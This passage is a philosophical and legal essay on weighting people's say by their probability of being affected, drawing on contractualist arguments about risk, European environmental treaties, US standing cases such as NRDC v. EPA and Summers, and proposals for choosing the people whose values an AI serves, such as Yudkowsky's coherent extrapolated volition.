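Contractualists disagree about whether small risks of serious harm are like the viewers' annoyance. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, discounts each person's complaint by the improbability of the harm. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes one of Frick's examples, in which rescuing a trapped miner would use money that could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 per cent for each of 100 other miners. The safety measures would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue the trapped miner because nobody else has as strong a complaint. Likelihood weights would give the opposite answer, since the 100 miners together have 2 votes to his 1.

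Frick admits, however, that his theory "goes too far" when enough people are at risk. With 1,000 other miners, the safety measures would save 20 lives on average, and he thinks that once enough deaths are expected, we should leave the trapped man. To explain this, he has to add other principles, such as a concern for the total loss of life. The same conflict arises in public health, where Geoffrey Rose's "prevention paradox" describes how saving the most people can conflict with saving those most at risk. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, concludes that Frick's kind of theory fits our intuitions in many of these cases but perhaps not all.

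Rüger thinks adding up the miners' risks differs from adding up annoyances. Nobody ever suffers the viewers' total annoyance, but if the mine stays dangerous, somebody will probably die. The philosopher Tomi Francis starts from "partial aggregation", the view that many somewhat less serious harms can outweigh a serious one but no number of trivial harms can. Francis argues that we should sometimes protect many people from a small risk of serious harm instead of protecting a few who are certain to suffer the same harm.

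By that standard, the islanders could reasonably lose to people who might lose their homes, but not to people who would each save ten cents. A weighted vote could reflect this difference only if officials left out trivial effects when measuring the stakes, and they would have to decide which effects are trivial.

The islanders might also have a right that no vote can remove. Angell and Huseby suggest combining autonomy with an idea of equal moral worth that forbids sacrificing some people's vital interests to benefit others, except in extreme cases. Such a right would protect the islanders whatever their voting weights, because the fate of their homes would not be put to a vote.

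### Leaving small risks out

An inclusion threshold of one in a thousand would exclude the other eight billion people and leave the islanders to decide alone. They would presumably refuse the station, and on average 8,000 people would lose their homes so that 1,000 could keep theirs.

There are still good reasons for a threshold. People routinely accept very small risks of death when they cross a road or cook with gas, as Steuwer notes, so few would study the case for an asteroid station. Small errors also matter more when officials multiply them by a large population. If they put everyone's risk at one in a million when it is really zero, they add 8,000 unwarranted votes, more than enough to displace the islanders.

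The case against thresholds resembles an argument about individual decisions in *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022). Barrington argues that someone who ignores improbable possibilities altogether will be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a small risk of something bad and the same risk of something much worse. Similarly, a voting threshold of one in a thousand treats a 1 in 2,000 chance of death like a one-in-a-trillion chance, and like a 1 in 2,000 chance of a lost parcel. Barrington adds that this person won't take any bet on the possibility she ignores. In the same way, people at risk from asteroids would have no say over the station even if it displaced nobody and cost one dollar, so whoever had to pay the dollar could refuse.

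Small risks also accumulate. If 10,000 independent decisions each give a woman a one-in-a-million chance of harm, her total risk is about 1 per cent (1 − 0.999999^10,000). That is ten times the threshold, but she had no vote in any of the decisions. If everyone in the world faced the same risks, the decisions would harm about 80 million people, none of whom would have had a vote on the decision that harmed them.

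A government could exploit the threshold by splitting a dangerous programme into thousands of small decisions. One remedy is to apply the threshold to the whole programme, or to everything the government does in a year. But somebody must decide which decisions to group together, and the larger these groups of decisions are, the closer the rule comes to Goodin's, under which nearly everyone votes on nearly everything.

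Likelihood weights without a threshold would give the woman a millionth of a vote each time. That is almost useless to her alone, but she and the other people at the same risk would have 8,000 votes between them, which could protect her as long as the group wanted the same thing. A threshold could preserve some of this protection if it applied to a group's expected number of victims instead of each member's risk. With a threshold of ten expected victims, for example, the eight billion people at risk from asteroids would qualify, and a delegate could cast their 8,000 votes without a world election.

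### The victim who had almost no vote

Someone with a one-in-a-million chance of losing her home may still lose it. Her loss is then as great as an islander's, even though her vote counted for only a millionth as much.

Moral philosophers have argued about the similar question of whether a person's complaint against an act should shrink because the act probably won't harm her. Otsuka (2015), in *Risking life and limb*, thinks it sometimes shouldn't. In an example of his that Steuwer reports, a comet is bringing a deadly pathogen to the United States, and the government can stop it in two ways. The first would cause Bob Johnson, a Floridian, to lose a leg. The second would release dust over California and kill exactly one of its forty million people, the one with a certain genetic predisposition. If we discount each Californian's complaint to one forty-millionth of a complaint against death,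 Bob's is the strongest and the government should release the dust. Otsuka replies that a real person will die, and that our not knowing who she is doesn't weaken her complaint.

He gives the same answer if a roulette wheel would pick the victim at random. Steuwer agrees in the dust case but not in the wheel case, because before the wheel spins, no particular Californian has more than a one-in-forty-million chance of dying.

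A weighted vote gives the same result for the dust and the wheel. The Californians' probabilities add up to 1, the same as Bob's, but death is worse than losing a leg, so their total expected stake is larger. Bob therefore loses his leg, as Otsuka thinks he should. Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose trustees for people who can't represent their own interests, and one could imagine a trustee for whichever Californian is going to die. With an undiscounted stake, that trustee would have as much weight as all forty million Californians together. So if everyone at risk votes the same way, discounting the victim's stake doesn't change the result. Contractualists can't avoid the dispute over discounting this way, because they don't add the discounted complaints together.

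Frick's main argument for discounting appeals to what is best for each person. In his example, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death, independently of the other children. Rüger illustrates the argument by assigning a value of 10 to full health, 8 to life with a paralysed leg and 0 to death. The risky vaccine then has an expected value of 9.99 for each child and the safe one 8, so someone who cared only about one particular child would choose the risky vaccine. As this is true of every child, Frick thinks we could justify the choice to each of them, including the thousand or so who would die.

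If the children's parents voted for the vaccine with the higher expected value, they would choose the risky one unanimously, whatever their weights. But suppose everyone knows exactly which 1,000 children the risky vaccine will fail to save. Frick now rejects that vaccine, because a doomed child has a stronger complaint than anyone else. It would still win a vote weighted by stakes, because the parents of the other 999,000 children have 2 units at stake each, for a total of 1,998,000, while the parents of the doomed children have 8 each, for a total of 8,000. Frick's argument for discounting also applies to votes. But he protects the doomed children by refusing to add up complaints, and a weighted vote adds up stakes, so it doesn't protect them.

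Rüger objects that discounting harms by their probability lets ignorance alone change what we should do. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will shoot either at the one weak box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 strong ones, slightly disfiguring everyone in them and lowering their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists will save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so under Frick's theory we would let the person in the weak box die. A vote weighted by stakes is more consistent, but Rüger wouldn't welcome the result, because the person in the weak box dies in both cases. With opaque boxes, all 26 hostages vote to have the weak box shot at, and with clear ones the other 25 outvote Zeta by 12.5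 to 10.

### When everyone votes for the gamble

Fleurbaey has also argued that it can be wrong to choose an option merely because it offers everyone better prospects. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) imagine two children, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa gives them a medicine. The first medicine would leave both with a considerable visual impairment, rated 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The second would give one child full sight and leave the other with a severe impairment, rated 0.65, and each child is equally likely to get full sight. The second medicine therefore offers each child 0.825 on average.

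Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that Teresa rightly gives extra importance to whoever is worse off. If she knew which child, Adam or Bill, would lose from the second medicine, she would choose the first. They argue that you should choose an option now if you know you would rightly prefer it whatever the missing facts turned out to be. So Teresa should choose the first medicine, although the second is better for each child in expectation.

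Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply this to a 2009 decision by the US Preventive Services Task Force, which recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits. Screening would have helped women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think public officials should also care about these women, and shouldn't treat a small expected benefit to everyone as sufficient justification.

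Changing the voting weights can't meet this objection. If Adam's and Bill's guardians vote on the children's prospects, both choose the second medicine, and no weights can defeat a unanimous vote. Even a trustee representing whichever child will lose would have only 0.15 units against the other child's 0.2. To win, she would need weights that gave very strong priority to people who end up badly off, and taking square roots, as in the earlier example of Ann and Bill, wouldn't be enough.

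A defender of voting could reply that adults have a right to gamble with their own prospects. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that people become more autonomous when others follow their poorly informed preferences. They also say that autonomy requires us to respect only the choices a person has a right to make, and the medicine is Teresa's to give. That second answer doesn't apply to votes, because the all-affected principle gives people a right to share in decisions that affect them. Under that principle, a town owes a vote to people whose wells it may foul, even though Teresa owes Adam and Bill no vote on her medicine.

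The victim may also have a claim to help after the harm occurs. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that theories like Frick's can't explain why victims of risky but permitted activities should receive compensation. Likelihood weights don't explain it either, so a town would need a separate compensation scheme, which could affect people's votes. If the town promised to pay the full cost of replacing A's well, A would have little left to lose, so her expected stake would almost disappear. But her likelihood weight would stay the same if officials based it on the chance that the well goes bad.

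### Risks that fall on everyone at once

Likelihood weights depend on each person's own probability, so they don't show whether people's risks are connected. Take a village where each of 1,000 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The villagers have one unit of weight between them in each of these cases:

| How the deaths occur | Chance that anyone dies | Average number of deaths if anyone dies |
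|---|---|---|
| Exactly one villager dies, chosen at random | 100% | 1 |
| Each villager's risk is independent | 63% | 1.6 |
| Either everyone dies or nobody does | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Steuwer compares the same three patterns among the forty million Californians, with an expected death toll of one in each case. The roulette wheel kills exactly one person. In another of Otsuka's cases, each Californian has a gun pointed at them with an independent one-in-forty-million chance of firing. There is a 63 per cent chance of at least one death, a 26 per cent chance of at least two and an 8 per cent chance of at least three. Steuwer adds a case in which a gas has a one-in-forty-million chance of killing everyone in the state.

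The philosopher Victor Tadros thinks we have a special reason to avoid making a death certain, so he would prefer a gamble in which either nobody or two people die to one certain death. Steuwer answers that a death is just as bad for the victim however many others die with her. If that is right, we should treat cases with the same expected number of deaths alike, as we do when we weight people by their likelihood of being affected.

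But Steuwer also shows that people who judge risks by their outcomes will find it hard to treat the cases alike. The worst-off Californian, whoever that turns out to be, is certain to die under the wheel, has a 63 per cent chance of dying under the guns and has only a one-in-forty-million chance under the gas. If we discount that person's complaint by the probability of death, the gas seems almost harmless compared with what Bob faces. We could add the discounted complaints of the second worst-off Californian, the third and so on, to reach a total of one expected death. But Steuwer finds no good reason to add up these complaints and not the football viewers'. A weighted vote avoids this dilemma only because it adds up both sets of complaints.

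Another reason to give special treatment to a disaster that would strike everyone at once is that the victims may be unable to help each other. If a flood ruins only one villager's house, her neighbours can take her in, but they can't if it ruins theirs too. Expected stakes can reflect this if officials estimate how much worse the flood would be for her when it also hits her neighbours, but likelihood weights cannot, because they depend only on her chance of being affected. Likelihood weights would also let two outsiders who were certain to benefit from a project outvote the whole village, even if the project had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone there.

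However, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument doesn't apply when everyone will share the same fate. No villager will gain at another's expense, so there is no eventual loser for the others to outvote. The danger comes from outsiders, and a veto could protect the villagers better than larger weights. For example, any project with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the village could require the consent of a majority of its residents.

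### Fractional votes and equal status

Even if fractional votes led to good decisions, the people who received them might still feel slighted. In a passage that Angell and Huseby quote, Goodin and Tanasoca say that giving more votes to people with more material interests would "fly in the face of the equalizing impulse" behind democracy.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that when stakes are very unequal, equal power is itself disrespectful, because it leaves people with a lot to lose at the mercy of people with little at stake. If a whole nation voted on each village's local affairs, everyone would have an equal vote, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey think this would show everyone equal respect only "at a low level", and that letting each village run its own affairs would show everyone more respect.

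They also point out that every election so far has used unequal weights, because members of the electorate have one vote each and outsiders have none. A woman just across the border with a 5 per cent chance of a fouled well currently has no vote on the dump, so a twentieth of a vote would give her more say. A resident who has always had a full vote would feel very differently about getting a twentieth.

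Brighouse and Fleurbaey take the risk of stigma seriously elsewhere. They reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, and they oppose grading ordinary adults by moral competence because a public low ranking would harm people's interest in recognition. A likelihood weight is less insulting than either, because it can depend on the height of someone's house instead of the quality of her judgement, and it changes from one decision to the next. It would become more insulting if the same people received fractional weights year after year.

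But their answer defends weighting people by their stakes, and it doesn't always extend to weighting them by likelihood. Suppose a new road might kill Max, while Nora will hear a little more traffic. Officials can't tell Max that he has almost no vote because he has less at stake than Nora. When the possible effects are similar in size, officials can at least tell a person with a small vote that she has less to fear than her neighbours.

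Equal votes can sometimes produce a similar result without ranking anyone, because people with little at stake may not vote. In Brighouse and Fleurbaey's example, a 40 per cent minority with high stakes can win if enough of the majority don't vote. If the whole minority votes, it wins when turnout among the majority is below two thirds. Equal votes are much less likely to have this effect when very large numbers of people face very small risks. If only 100 million people were at risk from asteroids, likelihood weights would let the islanders win by 1,000 to 100. With equal votes, they would win only if fewer than 1 in 100,000 of the others voted.

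## Laws that admit people because they are likely to be affected

In much of Europe, people who live just across the border from a proposed dump may have a legal right to comment on it, even though they have no vote on it. Environmental treaties give such rights to people who are "likely to be affected", and American courts apply a similar test to people who want to sue. Officials and judges have therefore had to decide how likely the effect must be and whose estimate to trust.

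### The public concerned

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 is a treaty on access to environmental information, decisions and courts, and most European countries have joined it. Article 2(5) defines the "public concerned" as people "affected or likely to be affected by, or having an interest in" an environmental decision. Before the authorities approve a large project, these people can see the relevant documents and send comments, which the authorities must take into account. They don't get a vote, but they can usually challenge the decision in court. The EU's AI Act uses words similar to those of Article 2(5) for the groups that some users of high-risk systems must identify.

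A Compliance Committee examines complaints that countries have broken the treaty. Schneider and Andrusevych (2026) collect its findings in *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004–2025*, and regard them as binding once the member countries have endorsed them. The committee reads the definition of the public concerned broadly. A nuclear power station may concern more people, in more countries, than a slaughterhouse. People living along the route of a power line in Kazakhstan belonged to the public concerned, and tenants generally belong to it as well as owners. Some people, such as anglers who want a river to stay fishable, qualify because of their interests, whatever their risk. Environmental organizations that meet the requirements of national law qualify automatically.

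Probability matters most when the danger is an accident. In a case about the Temelín nuclear power station in the Czech Republic, the committee held that people could belong to the public concerned "even if the risk of an accident is very small". It also considered how bad an accident would be, whether it could harm the people within range and their surroundings, and what those people feared. In its findings on a British plant, it added that authorities must not use statistical risk alone to decide who is affected.

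This comes closer to a threshold for expected stakes than to one for probability, because it could admit someone like Max, who had a tiny chance of being killed by the road. But the committee doesn't multiply probability by stakes, and because it also considers fears, it could admit someone whose expected loss is tiny. One reason to consider fears is that fear of an accident can spoil people's lives even if the accident never happens. But an alarming campaign could then enlarge the public concerned without any change in the danger.

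The committee avoids the circularity by looking at what a plant might do once it is running, not at how likely the government is to approve it. People near a plant therefore have the same right to comment whether the government is almost certain to reject it or almost certain to approve it.

### The dispute over Hinkley Point

The Espoo Convention of 1991 covers projects whose effects may cross a border. Under Article 2(6), the country planning a project must let the public "in the areas likely to be affected" abroad take part in the environmental impact assessment, with opportunities equivalent to those of its own public. That country also makes the initial judgement about whether the project is likely to harm any foreign area, so it has an incentive to decide that it is not.

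In March 2013 the British government approved Hinkley Point C, a two-reactor nuclear power station in Somerset, without consulting the Irish public. An Taisce, an Irish conservation charity, challenged the approval in the High Court. The site is 150 miles from the Irish coast, according to the BBC's *An Taisce Hinkley Point nuclear plant challenge fails*. The government accepted that a nuclear accident could be very severe, but said it had already dealt with that possibility. It argued that it had to consult other EU countries only about significant effects with a "real risk" of happening.

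The judge, Mrs Justice Patterson, agreed with the government. The Irish Times' *An Taisce loses UK challenge over Hinkley nuclear plant* reports that she considered it "highly artificial" to call an effect likely merely because nobody could rule it out. She added that An Taisce's reading would entitle Irish people to a consultation, but the documents would cover only problems that were unlikely to affect them.

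This is hard to fault as an account of what "likely" ordinarily means. But it excluded Irish objectors from the consultation because the plant was judged safe enough, so they couldn't use the consultation to dispute that judgment. Some would presumably have wanted to question the judge's view that the government could rely on its regulators' expertise to deal with the outstanding issues.

The British government later softened its position a little. The Oireachtas (2018), Ireland's parliament, heard that Britain wrote to the Irish government in December 2016 after a recommendation from a committee under the Espoo Convention. Britain still thought significant harm to another country was unlikely, but asked whether Ireland would find a formal notification useful. This is a sensible way to handle a doubtful case, because notifying a neighbour is much less of a burden than giving it a vote.

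Sylvia Kotting-Uhl, a German Green politician, had meanwhile complained to the Aarhus committee, which adopted its findings on 19 June 2017 (Oireachtas, 2017). The committee found against Britain, reasoning that a nuclear accident can do harm far beyond national borders, so the public in the areas that could be harmed should be able to take part, whichever country they live in.

The High Court was applying the EU directive on significant environmental effects that An Taisce had relied on, while the committee was applying the broader Aarhus definition. Even so, both were considering the same small risk from the same reactors. The court treated the low probability of an accident as a reason to leave people out, while the committee allowed the severity of an accident to make up for its low probability.

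The committee's decision came too late to be much use. Under the Aarhus Convention, people should be able to take part while all options are open, but builders had started work on Hinkley Point C in 2016. Kotting-Uhl wanted them to stop until Britain had consulted its neighbours, but The Consultation Institute, in *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention*, thought the ruling very unlikely to affect the project. In a letter to Germany in July 2017, *Espoo Implementation Committee Recommendations* (2017), the British government denied any breach, offered newer environmental information and invited comments. People abroad could therefore challenge the government's estimate, but winning took four years, and by then they could only comment on a plant already under construction.

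The committee has since used distance to decide a simpler case, in which Spain extended the life of two reactors at Almaraz until 2027 and 2028. Schneider and Andrusevych report that the committee thought people in Portugal "undoubtedly" belonged to the public concerned, because the border was only 100 kilometres away. Distance works like the rough public bands described earlier, so it can be applied without agreement on the chance of a meltdown.

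### A cancer risk of 1 in 129,000

In the United States, the likelihood of harm helps determine who may sue. A plaintiff in a federal court needs standing, which means she has an injury, the defendant's conduct causes it, and the court could remedy it. The injury must be "actual or imminent" and not "conjectural" or "hypothetical". This rule is hard to apply to pollution, which may slightly raise everyone's risk of an illness that few people will get.

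This difficulty decided the early stages of *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a case in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer and so exposes people to more ultraviolet radiation. An international agreement, the Montreal Protocol, had banned new production from 2005 except for critical uses. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed 16.8 million pounds of new production and consumption under that exception. An expert for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group with nearly half a million members, estimated that this would cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts.

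The court at first dismissed the case because it considered the annual risk to NRDC's members trivial. NRDC asked for a rehearing and argued that any "scientifically demonstrable increase in the threat of death or serious illness" should be enough. The EPA's expert, who had built the model both sides were using, then told the court that it made more sense to measure the risk over a lifetime. By the EPA's figures, the rule gave each person a 1 in 129,000 chance of nonfatal skin cancer. An industry group put it at 1 in 200,000. The court inferred that two to four of NRDC's members would develop cancer because of the rule, and reversed its decision.

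The same danger looked very different when measured over a different period. If we assume a 70-year lifetime with the risk spread evenly, a lifetime risk of 1 in 200,000 is a risk of 1 in 14 million a year, and half a million members could expect one case every 28 years. Any inclusion threshold therefore requires someone to choose the period over which to add up the risk and which decisions to group together.

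The court's reasoning also leaves unclear whether the size of the group matters. If a 1 in 129,000 risk is itself an injury, any member could sue alone. But if the injury is the two to four expected cancers, a similar group with 5,000 members might fail, because the rule would have only a 2 to 4 per cent chance of giving even one of them cancer. The court said that the risk was sufficient "even if a quantitative approach is appropriate" and declined to say whether such an approach was appropriate. Other appeals courts had already disagreed about how small a risk could be and still suffice.

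Standing got NRDC a hearing, but NRDC lost the case. It had argued that the EPA's rule violated decisions that the countries in the Montreal Protocol had made about existing stocks of the pesticide. The court held that those decisions weren't law that an American court could enforce.

The judges had good reason to be cautious about small risks. They quoted an earlier warning that if every speculative increase in risk counted, plaintiffs could describe any hypothetical injury as an increased risk of future injury. They generally require a "substantial probability" of injury, although 1 in 129,000 is hardly substantial in the ordinary sense. When the consumer group Public Citizen challenged a car-safety standard, arguing that it increased the risk to members who drive or ride in cars, the D.C. Circuit (2007) asked for more evidence before deciding whether the group had standing. In Europe the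 government makes the first estimate and outsiders have to dispute it, but in America the people who want a hearing have to produce an estimate themselves, which favours large organizations that can pay for experts.

### Unnamed victims and chains of guesses

The Supreme Court has since made it harder to sue over a probability of harm. *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009) began when the United States Forest Service exempted some small logging projects from its usual procedures for public notice, comment and appeal. Environmental groups sued to challenge the exemption. Justice Breyer thought they had standing if there was a realistic likelihood that the change would harm at least one of their members. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, rejected this test and required the groups to identify at least one member who would be harmed.

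The arithmetic supports Breyer. If 100,000 members each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of using a forest that the exempted projects would damage, about 100 would use one on average, and at least one virtually certainly would. Scalia's rule still excludes them if nobody can identify them, whereas a trustee for whichever Californian is going to die would represent someone nobody can identify. The law professor Bradford Mank prefers a "realistic threat" of harm as the test, and a Jotwell review of his article describes the rejection of probabilistic standing as potentially the main effect of the case.

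After *Summers*, NRDC could not safely rely on an estimate of two to four cancers among unnamed members. It could still name one member and claim that the rule had raised her risk by 1 in 129,000, because the pesticide endangers every member a little. A logging project like the one in *Summers* harms only the people who use that piece of forest.

Four years later, in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights organizations challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They expected the government to record their own conversations with foreign clients and sources. The Supreme Court held that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that the plaintiffs' claimed injury depended on too many guesses. For the plaintiffs to be harmed, the government would have to target their contacts under this law instead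 of some other power, and a special court would have to approve the surveillance. The interception would also have to succeed and catch conversations in which the plaintiffs took part.

Long chains reduce probabilities quickly. If each of the five steps had an 80 per cent chance of following from the last (an invented figure), the chance of all five would be 33 per cent. But that is still more than 40,000 times the risk that gave NRDC standing. If probability were the only test, at least one of the two cases would have been wrongly decided.

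Some of the plaintiffs had spent money to avoid surveillance, for example by travelling to meet people in person. The Court refused to count these costs, because otherwise anyone could create standing by paying to avoid a remote danger. By that reasoning, A couldn't get standing by buying a water filter if the threat to her well was too speculative. The Aarhus committee, in contrast, treats people's fears as part of the evidence that a decision concerns them.

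The Court conceded in a footnote to *Clapper* that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead of near-certainty. It also required a substantial risk in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), when it refused to hear claims that federal officials would pressure social media companies into suppressing the plaintiffs' posts. Neither decision sets a minimum probability. In *Standing Uncertainty*, Sand proposes that courts use expected value to help decide which risks are substantial, so that a smaller chance of injury would be enough when the possible injury was worse.

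### Nash's proposal

The law professor Jonathan Nash would go further. In *Standing's Expected Value* (2013), he argues that anyone who faces an expected loss greater than zero has suffered an injury for the purposes of standing. If a case of skin cancer costs $20,000, a 1 in 129,000 chance of it is an expected loss of about 16 cents, which would count as an injury. The forest users in *Summers* and the plaintiffs in *Clapper* would probably qualify too, and Nash accepts that his proposal casts doubt on many Supreme Court decisions.

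He answers the charge of radicalism by arguing that American law already implicitly recognizes some kinds of standing based on probability, and that the Constitution doesn't forbid it. The decision in NRDC's favour is some evidence for this, although the court was careful not to endorse calculation as a method.

Nash's rule has an advantage over a fixed probability threshold because it doesn't exclude people who face a small chance of a disaster. But if any positive expected loss is enough, neither the size of the loss nor its probability matters. The rule then admits almost everyone with any chance of harm, as Goodin's does for voting. This is less troubling in court than in an election, because extra plaintiffs can't outvote anyone.

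Bradley and Young (2024), in *Standing and Probabilistic Injury*, think that courts and commentators ask too much of standing doctrine in cases about probability. They complain, among other things, that scholars look for a single theory to cover cases that raise different questions. For example, a lawyer who suspects a wiretap is uncertain about a present fact, whether the government is already listening. A customer whose bank records have leaked knows about the leak but not whether a thief will ever use them. The probability could be the same in both cases, but the government could settle the lawyer's question by checking its records. It seems unfair to deny her standing for failing to prove something that only the government can check.

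### Equal rights above the line

None of these laws gives people more say as their risk increases. In an American court, a group of plaintiffs can be heard if one of them has standing, and adding a second with ten times the risk does not strengthen the group's right to a hearing. Under the Espoo Convention, foreigners in an area likely to be affected get an opportunity to participate equivalent to the local public's, however much their risks differ. Officials who read comments under the Aarhus Convention may pay more attention to people in greater danger, but the treaty has no formula for this.

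The laws therefore give people a hearing if they are likely enough to be affected, though likelihood is rarely the only test. The Aarhus committee requires a lower likelihood for graver harms, and the Supreme Court in *Summers* considered whether anyone could name the victim.

Some theorists think neighbours should have a vote as well as a hearing. Pârvu (2015), in *Extraterritorial Voting Rights from a Cosmopolitan Perspective*, mentions a nuclear plant on a river between two countries as an obvious case where people across the border might claim a vote. He also describes the political scientist Mathias Koenig-Archibugi's proposal for "fuzzy citizenship", which would give political rights to everyone likely to be affected by any decision a state might take, with stronger rights for people the state affects more intensely.

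Under the proposal, each country's legislature would include representatives elected by all non-residents, with voting power proportional to the country's share of world income. Foreigners would have ten times as much voting power in a country with 20 per cent of world income as in one with 2 per cent. The proposal therefore weights people's say by a rough measure of how much a state can affect outsiders. The likelihood of being affected determines only who qualifies, and nearly everyone would, because "any decision" covers so much.

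Pârvu doubts that a democracy trying to include outsiders should put the right to vote first. He sees more promise in forms of representation that bring outsiders' interests into public deliberation, which is closer to what the Aarhus Convention already offers people who live near another country's reactor.

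## Who would estimate the probabilities for an AI's values

The laws on reactors and pesticides deal with one project or rule at a time. The values that designers build into an AI system are harder to confine, because they guide everything the system does afterwards, including tasks nobody foresaw. An AI's value target is the set of values or preferences that its designers build it to serve. If people's say in the target were weighted by their probability of being affected by it, someone would have to estimate that probability for each person, and whoever did so would influence which values the AI ended up with.

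### Extrapolating the wishes of everyone alive

One well-known proposal needs no such estimates because it counts everyone alive. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that a superintelligent AI should do what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in Yudkowsky's sense Fred wants box B. The AI would work out what everyone would want in this sense, allowing for how people would change one another's minds, and would act on those wishes where they largely agreed.

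The extrapolation base is the group of people whose idealized wishes the AI combines. Yudkowsky's base is all living people. He writes that the programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". He also wants to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the design. To find a rule that enemies could accept, he imagines terrorists building such an AI and asks what he would advise them. Neither side would adopt the other's values, but each could ask the other to include everyone in the base.

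This base also lets people correct some of the designers' mistakes. If leaving out chimpanzees was wrong, the extrapolated wishes of humankind could lead to their inclusion. Yudkowsky rejects a system that simply grants each person's own wish, partly because people could move from a collective system to an individual one but not back.

Everyone is included, but they don't all have the same influence on every question. Yudkowsky says that a weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. This resembles weighting people by their stakes, except that it measures how strongly they want something instead of how much it would affect them. He strongly dislikes giving more weight to wise or kind people, because he thinks programmers who wrote their own definition of wisdom into the AI would be taking over the world by proxy. Likelihood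 weights raise the same worry, because programmers would have to define "affected" and choose how to estimate it.

Arbital's later account of the proposal, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, explains why the base includes living humans but not other mammals, aliens or the dead. One reason is that living people can object to a project that ignores them, or withdraw their support. That doesn't explain why the base includes infants and isolated tribes who have never heard of AI. Arbital's account includes them partly because their relatives might take offence and partly because they will be present in the future the AI shapes. The second reason is based on who will be affected, and it applies equally to people who will be born next year, whom the base leaves out.

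A commenter on the Arbital page lists other possible weightings, such as equal shares for everyone who has ever lived, or shares based on current influence. The commenter adds that equal shares for the living would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, and doubts that this would prevent a fight. This is a fair criticism of the claim that everyone will settle on equality. But likelihood weights would add another source of conflict, because people would have to agree on a forecast as well as a rule.

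The living can also be counted without knowing what the AI will do, so who belongs to the base doesn't depend on the AI's decisions. A similar dependence caused difficulty elsewhere in Yudkowsky's proposal. He wanted the AI to predict whether present choices threatened things that people would later value, but the AI's own actions would largely determine that future. In 2004 he was still trying to order the steps to avoid an infinite recursion.

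### People who may never exist

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum uses "standing" for the right to have one's values included when an AI's values come from society. Designers have to decide who has standing, how to measure each person's values and how to combine them. Baum compares standing to the boundary problem and argues that designers can't leave these decisions to the AI, because someone has to set up the AI's procedure first. Women in the United States, for example, first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

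One of his examples is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from the people who ride in it. Riders save time when it goes faster, but everyone else gets more pollution and has no say in the speed. According to a study he cites, programming alone can change a car's energy use per mile by 13 per cent, which is a lot across all the world's cars. A likelihood weight would give at least some say to the people who breathe the exhaust.

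Likelihood weights work less well for people who don't exist yet. Baum considers "posthumans", people greatly altered by technology. If most humans would rather stay as they are, a very powerful AI might create posthumans only if its designers had given them standing.

Suppose votes are weighted by likelihood of being affected, and all 8 billion living people are certain to be affected and oppose creating posthumans. The AI could create 80 billion posthumans, whose trustees all vote for creating them. If forecasters put the chance of creation at 5 per cent, the posthumans have 4 billion units of weight against the living people's 8 billion, so the AI doesn't create them. At 20 per cent they have 16 billion units, so it does. Forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent would both come true, as they did when two groups voted on a park.

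Comparing the options directly removed the need for a forecast in that case, but here it would require officials to say how much better or worse it is for a posthuman to exist than never to exist. Philosophers disagree about whether that comparison makes sense. David Benatar, whom Baum discusses, thinks bringing someone into existence can be bad for them but never good. On his view, possible posthumans could have a stake only in not being created.

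Officials couldn't ask posthumans what they want either. Baum suggests that someone alive would have to speak for people who don't exist yet, and the designers would have to choose that person. The values of living people are also hard to measure. He cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, in which the annual rates run from minus 6 per cent to infinity. A negative rate means that people care more about the future than the present, and an infinite rate means that they don't care about the future at all. An AI that served human values could therefore treat future generations very differently depending on which survey method its designers had used.

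### One choice for a system's whole future

A town can weight its residents one way when it votes on a dump and another way when it votes on a road. An AI's value target covers every later decision, so officials would have to estimate each person's chance of being affected by at least one of them. For a widely used system, that chance quickly approaches certainty. Suppose a system makes a million independent decisions, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of affecting Paul and a 1 in 10,000 chance of affecting Quentin. On average, the decisions would affect Paul 10 times and Quentin 100 times, but their likelihood weights would be practically equal because each has a better than 99.99 per cent chance of being affected at least once.

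For a general-purpose AI, then, likelihood weights would give almost every living person the same vote. This matches Yudkowsky's base, which he reached without estimating anything, and fits Goodin's view that equal votes suit bodies that decide many different things. But expected stakes don't level off in this way, so Quentin would have ten times Paul's weight if each effect were equally large.

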